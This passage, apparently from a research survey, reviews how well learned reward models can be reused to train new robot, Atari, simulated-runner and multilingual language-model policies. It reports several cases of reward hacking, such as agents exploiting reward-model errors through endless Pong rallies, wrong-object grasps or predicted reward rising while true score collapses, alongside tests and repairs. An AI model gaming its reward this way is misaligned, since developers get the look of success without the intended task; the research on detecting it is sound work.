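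A reward model can score successful videos accurately but still misjudge a policy's mistakes. *ReWiND* tested this by leaving demonstrations from the environment where the policy will train out of the reward model's training data. On successful videos of unseen tasks, the rank correlation between score and progress fell only from 0.79 to 0.77. When the model ranked failed, nearly successful and successful attempts by policies, the correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.18. The second result matters more for reuse because a new policy mostly fails at first.

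Researchers rely on such tests because training a policy on every candidate reward is impractical. *The Right Kind of Wrong* (2026) gives this reason for its benchmark of 250 attempts, which come from two policies that supplied none of the reward model's training data. *D&A* (2026) uses 54 attempts that are new to all the models it compares. Two earlier methods could not reliably compare these attempts, and prompting a strong general model worked far better. Some evidence suggests that such scores predict training results. In three simulated tasks, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy and the success of policies trained with it.

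### Policies trained on general-purpose rewards

Two of these projects used a trained reward model, unchanged, to improve a policy. The table gives success rates in per cent. VLC is an earlier video-and-language reward model.

| Reward model and test | What was new | Before | After | With another reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ReWiND*, simulation | 8 tasks | near 0 | 79 | about 40 (VLC) |
| *ReWiND*, real two-armed robot | Clutter, positions or wording in 3 of 5 tasks | 12 | 68 | 10 (VLC) |
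| Lee and colleagues, moving a toy monkey | Task and scene | 5 | 50 | 75 (human scores) |
| Lee and colleagues, opening a drawer | Task and scene | 10 | 80 | 90 (human scores) |

Both projects fine-tuned policies that had already learned from demonstrations, so neither shows that a general-purpose reward can train a robot from scratch. The novelty of the tests was also limited. *ReWiND*'s simulated tasks resemble the training tasks, such as closing a window after training on opening one. On the real robot, "open the red trash bin" was a training task, and the test added clutter around the bin. Lee and colleagues used a type of robot arm that appears in thousands of their reward model's training examples.

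*ReWiND* also used a true success signal. In simulation, success earned a bonus of 200, while the learned reward could contribute at most 1 per step over 128 steps. On the real robot, a person supplied the success signal. The bonus alone achieved almost nothing in simulation, so the learned reward was necessary, but it did not have to detect when the task was done. Lee and colleagues' reward model did, so their experiment is the stricter test of premise 4. Human scores show how much success was attainable in the same training time. With 20 trials per result, the difference between 50 and 75 per cent is only five successes and could be chance, but the rise from 5 to 50 per cent is unlikely to be.

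Later results are similar. *Grana* (2026) trained policies on 50 recorded attempts at one held-out task and 45 at another. The reward model that scored the attempts had no reward labels for either task. The policies succeeded in 65.0 per cent of trials on the first task and 66.7 per cent on the second, compared with 50.0 and 41.7 per cent for the best competing rewards. The difference was three successful trials on each task. The policies also learned from recordings, so they could not try new behaviour and discover what the reward model overrates.

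*RynnValue* (2026) trained policies through practice on four real tasks under unfamiliar conditions. Average success was 72.5 per cent with its own reward model and 52.5 per cent with the one from *Robometer* (2026), a general-purpose model trained by comparing attempts. A sparse reward gave 48.8 per cent, so the *Robometer* model added very little. Both learned rewards helped only modestly with placing a box in a drawer, because the camera could not show whether the robot's grip was secure.

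### Scoring errors and the wrong object

These models can make basic errors. Lee and colleagues describe three errors by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. It gave 5 out of 5 to a robot that failed to open a drawer, 2 out of 5 to one that opened it, and 5 out of 5 to one that held a toy monkey above a towel without putting it down. When prompted to describe the first video, the model described a firm grasp and a successful pull. *ReWiND*'s model gave a low score to a two-armed robot's successful dish-scrubbing demonstration, probably because the sponge was partly hidden and the large public dataset used in training has no two-armed robots.

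Training a policy can reinforce such errors. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a policy trained only on the scores of a general vision-language model earned steadily more reward on a nut-assembly task but never completed it. *ReWiND* limits this risk on its real robot by penalising departures from the original policy. With a weaker penalty, the robot sometimes pushed a cup along with its arm instead of picking it up. But the penalty also meant that *ReWiND* could not correct a policy that began by confidently performing the wrong task.

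Reward hacking can also occur while true success rises. *CriticHack* (2026) fine-tuned a policy to open a drawer with *Robometer*'s reward model. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the policy also learned to act on the wrong object. The same thing happened with Lee and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model, and again on a physical robot.

This can happen even if the reward model scores successes highest, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a policy opens the drawer in 30 per cent of attempts, handles the wrong object in 20 per cent and touches nothing in the rest. The reward model scores these outcomes 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, for an average of 0.44. Training makes outcomes that score above average more common, so at first both successes and wrong-object failures replace attempts that touch nothing. A developer who checks only that successes score higher than failures, and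 that the success rate is rising, will not notice that wrong-object failures are rising too. The success rates in the table above cannot rule this out, because they do not distinguish between kinds of failure.

*CriticHack* uses this explanation to derive a test that needs only attempts by the initial policy, so developers can run it before any fine-tuning. It also offers a repair, in which the reward model scores each attempt again on images altered to put every object the instruction does not name back in its original place. Moving the wrong object then earns no extra reward, and the unwanted behaviour no longer increased in either simulated task or on the robot. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) instead trains its reward model on a policy's own successes and failures. It updates the reward model as the policy changes, rather than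 freezing it, to keep the training data close to what the policy does.

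## New agents trained on frozen reward models in Atari and HalfCheetah

Most of the robot experiments reused a reward with a new task, object or body. Training a new agent in the original setting changes only the agent, so a failure is easier to explain. Researchers have done this in Atari games and on simulated robots, where the game score or the simulator provides a true reward for comparison.

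### Endless rallies in Pong

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues tested a variant of their method that collected comparisons only at the beginning of training instead of throughout. The reward model therefore received no judgements of anything the agent learned to do later. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to win any, resulting in extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events.

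They explain that the agent visits different states as it improves, so a reward model trained on early behaviour captures only part of the true reward. In Pong, the missing part is probably the reward for scoring. A beginner loses almost every point, so early clips show very few points being won. A reward model can learn from such clips that missing the ball is bad without learning that getting it past the opponent is good. An endless rally would then earn the highest possible reward.

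This variant is a harsh test of reuse because developers who keep a reward model would normally keep the finished one, which was trained on feedback about the agent's behaviour from beginning to end.

### Nine games with the finished reward model

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues tested finished reward models. They extended Christiano and colleagues' method with human demonstrations, which the agent imitates before joint training begins. In most runs, a program stood in for the human judge and based its preferences on the game score. It labelled up to 6,800 pairs of clips per run, each about 1.7 seconds long. The researchers blacked out the score display so the reward model could not infer the reward from it.

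Researchers froze the reward model from the best run of each of nine Atari games and used it to train a new agent from scratch for 50 million steps. The new agents did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained jointly with the reward model, and they did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. A frozen reward model should make learning easier, because its rewards are consistent from the first step, while in joint training they keep changing.

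In those three games, the reward predicted by the model rose sharply during training while the game score collapsed. The household study's DQN agent had failed because it rarely found any reward, but these agents found plenty of predicted reward. The reward model was therefore at fault, and the result was reward hacking. Joint training had worked well in the same games. In Private Eye, it reached about 52,000 points, compared with 42,500 for the same learning algorithm trained on the true reward.

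The test favoured reuse because the reward models came from the best runs and the labels contained no human mistakes. Human labels would probably have made the results worse. Reward models trained on them matched the game score poorly in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, partly because the judges wanted behaviour that the score doesn't reward. In Montezuma's Revenge they penalised deaths, which the game score does not, and the agent became passive. However, one reward model per game is too few to estimate how often a finished reward model fails.

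Ibarz and colleagues attribute the loopholes to imprecise timing. A comparison shows which clip is better but not which of its 25 steps earned the points. The reward model can therefore spread the reward over the steps before an event and still predict the comparisons correctly. Suppose picking up a key earns 100 points, and the model gives 20 for each of the last five steps towards it. The total is right, but an agent that repeatedly walks towards the key and stops one step short collects 80 each time, and the key is still there for the next attempt. A proper shaping term would subtract the 80 as the agent retreated, but the comparisons don't force a learned reward to do so.

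The reward models had looked sound before this test. Predicted and true reward agreed well on the finished agents' behaviour in most games, especially when summed over 1,000 steps. In Montezuma's Revenge, too, the model trained on the program's labels agreed with the score. But that check covered only the old agent's behaviour, and the new agent behaved differently.

### How fresh feedback closes a loophole

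In joint training, an agent that exploits an error in the reward model also generates the clips used to correct it. Ibarz and colleagues trained in 500 rounds of 100,000 steps. After each round, the program compared random pairs of clips of the agent's latest behaviour, and the reward model trained on these comparisons along with the earlier ones. If an agent spends a fifth of its time on an exploit, 36 per cent of random pairs include at least one clip of it. Whenever the other clip earned real points, the label contradicts the reward model, and further training lowers the reward for the exploit until the agent's own training stops favouring it.

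New comparisons could take several rounds to correct an exploit that appears late in training, because the labelling schedule implies about 50 comparisons per round at the start and only about 5 at the end. Ibarz and colleagues saw the score drop temporarily while the predicted reward rose, especially with noisy labels, but they found persistent reward hacking only with frozen reward models.

Feedback corrects the reward model only in states that the current agent visits. The finished model has been corrected for the loopholes that the first agent found, but it still contains any that the agent missed. A new agent starts from different random parameters and may find these. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports something similar in language models, where policies exploited even a reward model retrained on known exploits, mostly in new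 ways.

Fresh feedback can also do harm if it is wrong. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) studies agents whose observed reward includes a bonus for hacking. A reward model that kept learning from this signal would learn the bonus, so the researchers froze it after an initial training phase. The frozen model was good enough when the early data already captured the true reward, but otherwise the agent exploited the model's errors and performance collapsed. In the worst run, the predicted return climbed far above the highest true return possible. Developers who know that maximum could detect this kind of failure by comparing the predicted return with it, even if they cannot score the agent's behaviour.

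### Better first agents, worse successors

McKinney and colleagues looked for the causes of relearning failures in HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. They varied how long the first agent trained, from 1 million to 8 million steps, and kept the number of comparisons at 2,000. A program generated the preferences from the true reward, with some randomness. For each training length, they ran reward learning ten times, then froze each reward model and trained five new agents on it, for a total of 50 new agents per training length.

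Longer training improved the first agent, but new agents trained on the resulting frozen reward models performed worse. A developer who chose reward models by how well the original agents performed would therefore have kept the ones least suited to reuse. The new agents used the same learning algorithm and settings as the first, so a change of algorithm cannot explain the difference.

McKinney and colleagues suspect that the preference data are the cause. The comparisons were collected in 50 rounds of 40. Between rounds, the first agent trained for 20,000 steps when its total training was 1 million steps, and for 160,000 when the total was 8 million. If the agent needed 300,000 steps to run well, the shorter training would include 15 rounds before that point, or about 600 comparisons involving poor or middling behaviour. The longer training would include fewer than two such rounds, or about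 75 comparisons. In examples of the actual data, clips from an 8-million-step run clustered at high true rewards, while those from a 1-million-step run covered the range much more evenly.

On this hypothesis, the reward model learns fine distinctions between good runs but gets little information about how a bad run becomes a better one. A new agent needs that information from the start, although the first agent no longer does. Luo and colleagues' finding with GAIL on the same robot fits this hypothesis, since the final discriminator rewarded poor behaviour more than good behaviour.

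The evidence is still indirect, because McKinney and colleagues did not report adding comparisons of poor behaviour to the data from the long runs and checking whether new agents recover. They also found no such decline in a 10-by-10 grid world, where new agents did slightly better than the first ones even after long training. They think this world may be too simple, because the first agent either finds the best route or fails to explore at all. They also caution that the failures in Atari may have a different cause, because the timing errors described above could occur even with plenty of poor behaviour in the data.

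### An unvisited room and five reward networks

A second grid world shows how a reward model can be wrong in states that the first agent seldom visited. The grid has 20 by 20 cells, divided into two rooms by a wall with a narrow gap. The agent earns reward for staying in the inner room. The first agent usually stayed there, so there were few clips of the outer room. The reward model's output for the outer room depended mostly on chance, and it sometimes gave an outer cell a higher reward than any inner cell.

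McKinney and colleagues computed the new policies directly instead of training them by trial and error, so failed exploration cannot explain the results. With a single reward network, some new policies did much better than the first agent, and almost as many did much worse, earning close to nothing. When they trained five networks on different random samples of the data and averaged the outputs, every new policy did at least as well as the first agent. Averaging made almost no difference to the first agents, so its benefit was not apparent from joint training alone.

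Some simple statistics explain why averaging helps. Assume that each network's error in an unvisited cell is random, with a typical size (standard deviation) of $\sigma$, and that the networks err independently. The error of an average of $n$ networks then has a typical size of

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

or about $0.45\sigma$ for five networks. The new policy heads for the largest error, not a typical one. Among 200 unvisited cells, the largest error of a single network is about $2.7\sigma$ on average, and the largest error of a five-network average is about $1.2\sigma$. If the inner room's reward exceeds the usual output for unvisited cells by $2\sigma$, a single network will usually lure the new policy into the outer room and the average usually will not.

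Averaging reward networks reduces their errors only to the extent that those errors are independent. If all five networks learn the same mistake, their average contains it too. Christiano and colleagues' standard method already averaged several networks, yet the variant without fresh feedback still produced endless rallies in Pong. Averaging could not correct this because the networks had not learned that winning points is good. Ibarz and colleagues used a single network after finding that choosing clips by ensemble disagreement brought no improvement and slowed training. They did not test whether averaging would have helped the agents that trained on frozen rewards.

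### Frozen rewards that trained good agents

Reuse often works when the setting is unchanged. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) introduces REED ("Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics"), which gives the reward network a second task besides predicting preferences. Part of the network also learns to predict a compressed description of the next state from the current state and action. This task needs no labels, so the network can learn from everything the agent does, not only from the clips that a judge compares.

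Metcalf and colleagues then froze the reward models and trained new agents from scratch. On a walking task with a simulated four-legged robot, agents trained on frozen REED rewards matched joint training when the reward model had learned from 200 comparisons. With more comparisons, they beat joint training and learned faster than an agent trained on the true reward. On a two-legged walking task, they usually did slightly worse than joint training, which the researchers take as a sign of overfitting. Without the second task, frozen rewards for the four-legged robot did worse than, as well as, or better than joint training, depending on the number of comparisons.

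Several differences could explain the contrast with HalfCheetah. Metcalf and colleagues' agents began with a period of exploration that rewarded variety, and their reward was the average of three networks. McKinney and colleagues used a closely related algorithm without the exploration period, and a single reward network in HalfCheetah. Both differences fit McKinney and colleagues' explanations for relearning failures, but the robots and the choice of comparisons also differed, so the two studies do not show which factor matters.

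REED's good results also come from training under unchanged dynamics. Metcalf and colleagues do not report reusing a reward after the dynamics change, for example on a damaged robot. After such a change, a network that predicts where actions lead might reward an action for where it used to lead, as in the two-exit example.

A reward model can train a good agent even when it rewards the wrong thing. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, trained a reward model for a small grid world in which the agent must reach a goal block in one of two corners. When the agent reaches the block, it hides it from view. The network had learned to give a reward of about 1 when no goal block was visible and about 0 when one was. Michaud and colleagues confirmed this with handmade pictures, in which deleting the goal block raised the reward to nearly 1 even though the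 agent had not reached the goal.

Michaud and colleagues then put goal blocks in both corners at once. One block remained visible after the agent covered the other, so success earned a reward of about 0 instead of 1. But every other state earned slightly less than 0, so success was still the best outcome. Agents trained on this reward did almost as well as those trained on the true reward. The researchers point out that the reward would fail completely if the world contained an object that removed the goal blocks, because the agent would go to that object instead.

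In the Atari game Seaquest, the reward model relied mainly on another accidental cue, the score display. Hiding the display made the model's output much noisier, but new agents still learned from it, as their scores show.

| Game | Trained on the true reward | Trained on the learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Seaquest, score visible | 1,746 | 712 |
| Seaquest, score hidden | 934 | 540 |
| Breakout, score visible | 360 | 142 |
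| Breakout, score hidden | 259 | 90 |

In Seaquest, agents trained on the learned reward scored 41 per cent as much as those trained on the true reward when the display was visible, and 58 per cent as much when it was hidden. So losing its main cue did not make the reward model useless. These reward models had learned directly from the true reward on an expert's play, yet all the agents trained on them fell well short of those trained on the true reward, so better labels alone do not make a frozen reward model sufficient.

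In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found that irrelevant features, noisy preferences and hidden parts of the state can all make a reward model learn the wrong reward. An agent trained on such a model tends to move away from the model's training data, towards states where the predicted reward is high but the true reward is low.

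A more recent relearning study shows that the length of training also matters. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses feedback to repair flawed reward functions, then trains new agents on the repaired functions to look for the failures that McKinney and colleagues had found. The new agents were nearly optimal in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. In glucose monitoring, however, performance deteriorated when the new agents trained for many more steps than the researchers had used during the repair. The paper recommends using the same number of steps both times. This is sensible, but developers lose part of the appeal of reuse, which is the chance to train a stronger agent on the same reward for longer.

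### Testing a reward model before reuse

Relearning is the most direct test of a reward model because the new agents search for loopholes in it, which is what makes reuse risky. Developers need a true reward or human judges to score the new agents. They also need more than one agent, since in the two-room world roughly half the new policies did well on a single network's reward. The new agents should train for at least as long as the developers intend to train later, or a decline like the one in glucose monitoring will go unnoticed.

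A poor result may come from failed training rather than a bad reward model. Plotting predicted and true rewards together helps distinguish them, because both stay low when training fails, but only the predicted reward rises when the policy exploits an error in the reward model.

Even when relearning gives a good result, the reward model may fail if moves become less reliable. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with two reward functions for a small grid that contains a cliff. If every move succeeds, both rewards favour the same route, so relearning does not reveal the difference between them. If the agent sometimes slips, only one reward favours a detour away from the cliff.

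Gleave and colleagues therefore propose to measure the distance between the learned and true rewards directly, without training an agent. Subtracting one from the other would not work, because doubling a reward or adding a shaping term changes its values but not the best policy. Their measure, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), first removes any shaping by replacing the reward $R$ with

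$$R(s,a,s') + \gamma\mu(s') - \mu(s) - \gamma\bar\mu$$

where $\mu(s)$ is the average reward for a step from state $s$ with a random action and a random next state, and $\bar\mu$ is the average of $\mu$ over random states. To see that shaping disappears, add $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward, and let $m$ be the average of $\Phi$ over the random states. The four terms then change by

$$\left[\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\right] + \left[\gamma^2 m - \gamma\Phi(s')\right] + \left[\Phi(s) - \gamma m\right] + \left[\gamma m - \gamma^2 m\right] = 0$$

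EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen collection of transitions, and converts it into a distance:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The EPIC distance is 0 for rewards that agree perfectly, about 0.71 for unrelated rewards and 1 for exact opposites. Correlation ignores scale and constant shifts, so EPIC is unaffected by all three kinds of harmless change, as *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) also notes. It is also quick to compute, and a rough estimate for one of the simple tasks took 17 seconds.

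Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC on the maze with the moved wall from the AIRL experiments. They measured each learned reward's distance from the true reward using transitions from random behaviour, an expert, and a mixture of the two. They also trained new agents on each reward in both the original and altered mazes. The last two columns give the true reward those agents earned, where closer to zero is better.

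| Reward | Distance, random | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | New agents, same maze | New agents, moved wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression on the true reward | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Preference comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
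| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The rewards learned by regression and from preferences were close to the true reward, and new agents trained on them did well in both mazes. New agents trained on the two AIRL rewards, which were far from the true reward, did badly even in the original maze, where the dynamics had not changed. This was a failure of relearning, because the agents trained alongside the AIRL rewards had scored −5.4 and −5.1, about as well as an agent trained on the true reward. The results add to the doubts about AIRL, since Fu and colleagues and Qureshi and colleagues had both found that its state-only reward transferred well to the maze with the moved wall.

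Gleave and colleagues designed Mirage, the reward in the last row, to make the measure fail. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it gives more reward than the goal does. Random behaviour rarely reaches that spot and the expert never has a reason to go there, so on either kind of data Mirage appears closer to the true reward than any of the learned rewards. Yet a new agent trained on it does terribly. The problem shows up on data from the mixture, which often follows the expert around the wall and then strays.

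EPIC therefore depends on transitions that cover what a new agent might do. Transitions from agents trained on the reward model would be especially useful, because training leads those agents to states where the model's reward is too high. But collecting them requires the relearning that EPIC was meant to avoid.

With sufficient coverage, a theorem limits how much true reward a policy can lose by being optimal for the learned reward instead of the true one. For a true reward of typical size $\lVert R \rVert$, the loss is at most

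$$\frac{16K\,\lVert R \rVert}{1-\gamma}\,D$$

where $K$ measures how much more often the two optimal policies make some transition than the chosen collection does. The bound holds under changed dynamics too, but it is very loose. In a world with 16 states and 4 actions, $K$ can be as high as 1,024 when the collection covers all transitions evenly. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of size 1 and a distance of only 0.01, the theorem then allows a loss of up to about 1,600, although no policy can earn more than about 10 in total. In practice, developers have to rely on the observed link between distance and performance.

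A reward model's distance from the true reward can be a poor guide to how well new agents trained on it perform. In McKinney and colleagues' 10-by-10 grid, the distance grew after 400,000 steps of training, but the new agents did no worse. An increase in distance may reflect errors that no good policy encounters. *STARC* (2023) also proves that no measure of EPIC's type is "sound", so a small distance does not guarantee a small loss relative to the gap between the best and worst policies. This can happen when two rewards agree on large values for transitions that the dynamics make impossible, but disagree on small values for the possible ones. Their distance is then tiny even though they favour opposite behaviour.

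Outside benchmarks, developers usually have no true reward to compare with. Gleave and colleagues suggest carefully training one substitute on a large set of human judgements and measuring other reward models against it. A model's distance from the true reward is then at most its distance from the substitute plus the substitute's distance from the true reward. Developers can also test a reward model on handmade inputs, as Michaud and colleagues did when they deleted the goal block. For a bowl detector, they could try photographs of a kitchen table without a bowl, a bowl on the floor, and a poster of a bowl. These tests take little effort and don't require training a new agent, but they reveal only the errors that somebody thought to look for.

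## A reward model trained in one language used to align a model in another

Human judgements of text are expensive to collect, and most of those available to developers are in English. *Reuse Your Rewards* (Wu, Balashankar and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a reward model trained on judgements in one language (the source) can be used to align a model that writes in another (the target), that is, to adjust the model towards what people prefer.

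A reward model trained in one language could work in another because modern base models are trained on text in many languages and tend to represent the same content similarly in each. A reward model built on one may learn from English examples to favour accurate and complete summaries, and then apply the same criteria to summaries in Turkish. The approach also assumes that a good answer stays good when translated, which Wu and colleagues consider a mild assumption except where culture matters. It could fail if the base model handles the target language poorly, or if the reward model has learned accidental features of the source language, such as a preference for certain words.

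### Six languages and two tasks

For summarisation, Wu and colleagues used articles and summaries in German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese. People had rated each summary as good or bad. The base model was mT5-XL, which has 3.7 billion parameters. For open-ended dialogue, they used PaLM-2-XXS as the base model and human comparisons of answers in English, Spanish and Russian. Within each task, the reward model and the policy shared a base model, so the study does not test what happens when their base models differ.

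Each policy first went through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learned to reproduce example answers in the target language. Wu and colleagues call the result the unaligned model. They then applied the source-language reward model in two ways. In best-of-64 reranking, the unaligned model writes 64 answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest, so the policy itself does not change. In reinforcement learning, the policy $\pi_\theta$ trains to maximise

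$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y|x)}\right]$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the frozen reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the unaligned model. The second term penalises answers that the policy has made much more probable than they were before. Wu and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1.

Judges compared answers from the aligned and unaligned models. The win rate is how often they preferred the aligned one, so 50 per cent means no improvement. People judged only English and Spanish, with 250 comparisons per pairing for reinforcement learning and 100 for reranking. Two large language models, PaLM-2-L and GPT-4, judged every pairing. On summaries, their judgments matched human judgments 62 to 69 per cent of the time, about as often as people agree with one another.

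### Win rates against the unaligned model

The table gives the win rates for summarisation, in per cent, as judged by humans. At these sample sizes, the 95 per cent confidence intervals are roughly ±6 points for reinforcement learning and ±10 points for reranking.

| Language of the reward model | English, reranking | Spanish, reranking | English, reinforcement learning | Spanish, reinforcement learning |
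|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 61.0 | 64.0 | 64.4 | 64.2 |
| English | 60.9 | 67.4 | 61.4 | 65.9 |
| Spanish | 62.6 | 69.0 | 58.7 | 62.7 |
| Russian | 51.9 | 63.4 | 61.9 | 60.6 |
| Turkish | 61.8 | 66.3 | 63.3 | 64.9 |
| Vietnamese | 52.3 | 61.2 | 66.2 | 64.7 |

Reinforcement learning with every reward model improved the summaries in both languages. With reranking, only the Russian and Vietnamese reward models, applied to English, gave results that could be due to chance. In dialogue, Wu and colleagues relied on reranking because reinforcement learning had little effect. Reranking English answers with the Spanish reward model gave a win rate of 71.4 per cent, compared with 67.6 per cent for the English one. For Spanish answers, the English reward model gave a win rate of only 52.0 per cent, compared with 56.4 per cent for the Spanish one.

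PaLM-2-L judged summaries for all 30 pairings of different languages, and reranking beat the unaligned model in 26. The four failures occurred when the Russian and Vietnamese reward models were applied to German and English.

The reward models achieved this despite scoring poorly in ordinary tests. The German reward model classified 64.8 per cent of English summaries correctly, while always giving the more common answer would have scored 59.5 per cent. This accuracy hardly predicted which source language would work best. The best source language also depended on the optimisation method, since the Vietnamese reward model was among the worst for reranking English summaries and the best for reinforcement learning on them.

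### When another language's reward model does better

A reward model from a different language sometimes beat the one trained for the target language. Human raters compared too few summaries to establish this, because the largest such gap in the reinforcement learning results is under 5 points. The two language-model judges compared many more summaries, and in reranking, the English reward model did better than the native one according to both judges in all five other languages.

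| Target language | Native reward model, PaLM-2-L | English reward model, PaLM-2-L | Native reward model, GPT-4 | English reward model, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 52.3 | 56.4 | 49.0 | 52.6 |
| Spanish | 62.4 | 66.1 | 59.8 | 62.7 |
| Russian | 63.6 | 70.7 | 63.0 | 70.2 |
| Turkish | 60.4 | 67.2 | 66.6 | 67.0 |
| Vietnamese | 58.0 | 63.1 | 56.5 | 62.1 |

Wu and colleagues suggest that using a reward model trained in another language makes reward hacking harder. Suppose a Spanish reward model overrates summaries that contain a particular Spanish word. A policy that writes Spanish can learn to use the word, but a policy that writes German will almost never produce it, so it can't easily exploit the error even though the error is still in the reward model.

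One of the three pieces of evidence for overfitting is that foreign reward models beat native ones much less often when the target-language reward model is the judge. This would happen if the judge shared the native model's errors. But optimising a score tends to raise it anyway, so the result would be likely even without overfitting.

Wu and colleagues also translated the source-language ratings into the target language and trained new reward models on them. The new models were therefore trained on roughly the same judgements, but in the policy's language. They averaged a win rate of 57.5 per cent, compared with 58.8 per cent for the reward models trained on the untranslated ratings. Translation errors could explain this small gap.

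The words in a summary, ignoring their order, explained 65 per cent of the variation in a reward model's scores when it scored its own language and 63 per cent when it scored another. The 2-point difference is in the expected direction but only weakly supports the idea that reward models depend more on particular words when scoring their own language.

The full results are also evidence against a general benefit from mismatched languages. With PaLM-2-L as the judge, the six same-language pairings in reranked summarisation averaged 58.7 per cent and the 30 others averaged 58.8. With GPT-4 as the judge, the same-language pairings averaged 58.6 and the others 58.4 for reranking, and 59.0 and 58.4 for reinforcement learning. Each reward model and target language has equal weight in both averages, so a strong reward model or an easy language can't be masking a difference. There could still be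 overfitting if it hurts about as much as familiarity with the language helps.

A simpler explanation is that the English reward model was better. It was trained on about 14,000 ratings, while each of the others was trained on fewer than 9,000. Wu and colleagues suggest that English may also have had more annotators, and more careful ones, although they found that the amount of data did not explain the ranking of all six languages.

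Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, kept the amount of data equal by training separate reward models on 86,000 English comparisons and on machine translations of them into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. On tests in those four languages, the English reward models were on average 2.6 to 6.0 points more accurate than those trained in the language being tested. However, they were less accurate on Chinese chat, by 14.0 and 11.1 points for the two base models. No policy was optimized against the reward models in this test, so overfitting by the policy cannot explain the English advantage, but translation errors in the other languages' training data might explain it.

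Hong and colleagues instead attribute the advantage to how training changes the base model. They gave each reward model the same passages in five languages and measured how far its internal representations had collapsed into a single direction. Training on English kept the representations closest to the base model's, while training on Korean made them most alike. On this account, a reward model transfers well if reward training preserves the base model's knowledge of other languages.

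### Without fine-tuning data in the target language

In their earlier experiments, Wu and colleagues assumed that developers have example answers in the target language. To see what happens without such answers, they translated the fine-tuning data for summarisation, using English as either the source or the target. They compared the results with the unaligned model trained on real target-language data.

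With the English reward model and reranking, win rates were between 56 and 71 per cent when the policy learned from real target-language examples. With translated examples, they fell below 50 per cent in all five languages, and to 14.4 per cent in German. Reranking can only choose among the fine-tuned model's answers, so a poor model severely limits it. Reinforcement learning can change the model itself, and it kept the win rate above 50 per cent in every language except German. It was less reliable with English as the target, where win rates fell to between 19 and 38 per cent for three of the five source languages. Wu and colleagues attribute these low win rates to settings that they had not tuned for each language pair.

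Much of the loss came from a mismatch in style rather than translation errors. The English data included news articles, for example, while other languages had different mixtures of news and how-to guides. When Wu and colleagues translated target-language data into another language and back, which adds errors but keeps the style, the fine-tuned model recovered most of its quality.

They also repeated the test using only how-to guides, which were available in every language. This narrowed the gap between real and translated data, but reranking English summaries with the other five languages' reward models gave win rates of only 29 to 39 per cent, even with real English fine-tuning data. The paper does not explain these low rates. They may be because restricting the data to one source gave the reward models less to learn from.

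### Carrying the policy across instead

In the main experiments, the task and the kind of data stayed the same and only the language changed. Wu and colleagues also did not run policies aligned in the source language on target-language prompts, so their results show that rewards carry over between languages, but not that they carry over better than policies. They saw no sign of overoptimisation, but they optimised too lightly to rule it out under longer training. For summarisation, the policy learned during only the last 1,000 of 3,000 reinforcement learning steps, and the Russian policies changed little from their starting point.

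Other studies suggest that policies also carry over between languages. *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* (2024) reports that preference training on English alone improved a multilingual model's answers in other languages. Training on five languages raised the win rate in unseen languages from 46.3 to as much as 54.9 per cent. *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024) finds that English training also made a model's text less toxic in other languages, but notes that safeguards against malicious requests transfer poorly.

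Lin, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment*, trained either a reward model or a policy on several languages, aiming for a starting point that a few updates could adapt to a new language. They then adapted it with as few as 100 comparisons in the target language. Both versions beat training on those comparisons alone. When they adapted policies to French, starting from Romance languages worked no better than starting from unrelated ones. They treat the two versions as complementary and do not compare them directly, so it remains open whether transferring the reward model or the policy works better. Their method also updates the reward model on the new comparisons rather than reusing it unchanged.

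### Well-resourced languages and the rest

Later work supports reuse in languages that the base model knows well. Hong and colleagues had a model write four answers to each prompt, used a reward model to pick the best and worst, and trained the policy on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a policy from comparisons without a separate reinforcement learning stage. In all four languages, policies trained on the English reward model's choices did at least as well as those trained on a native reward model's.

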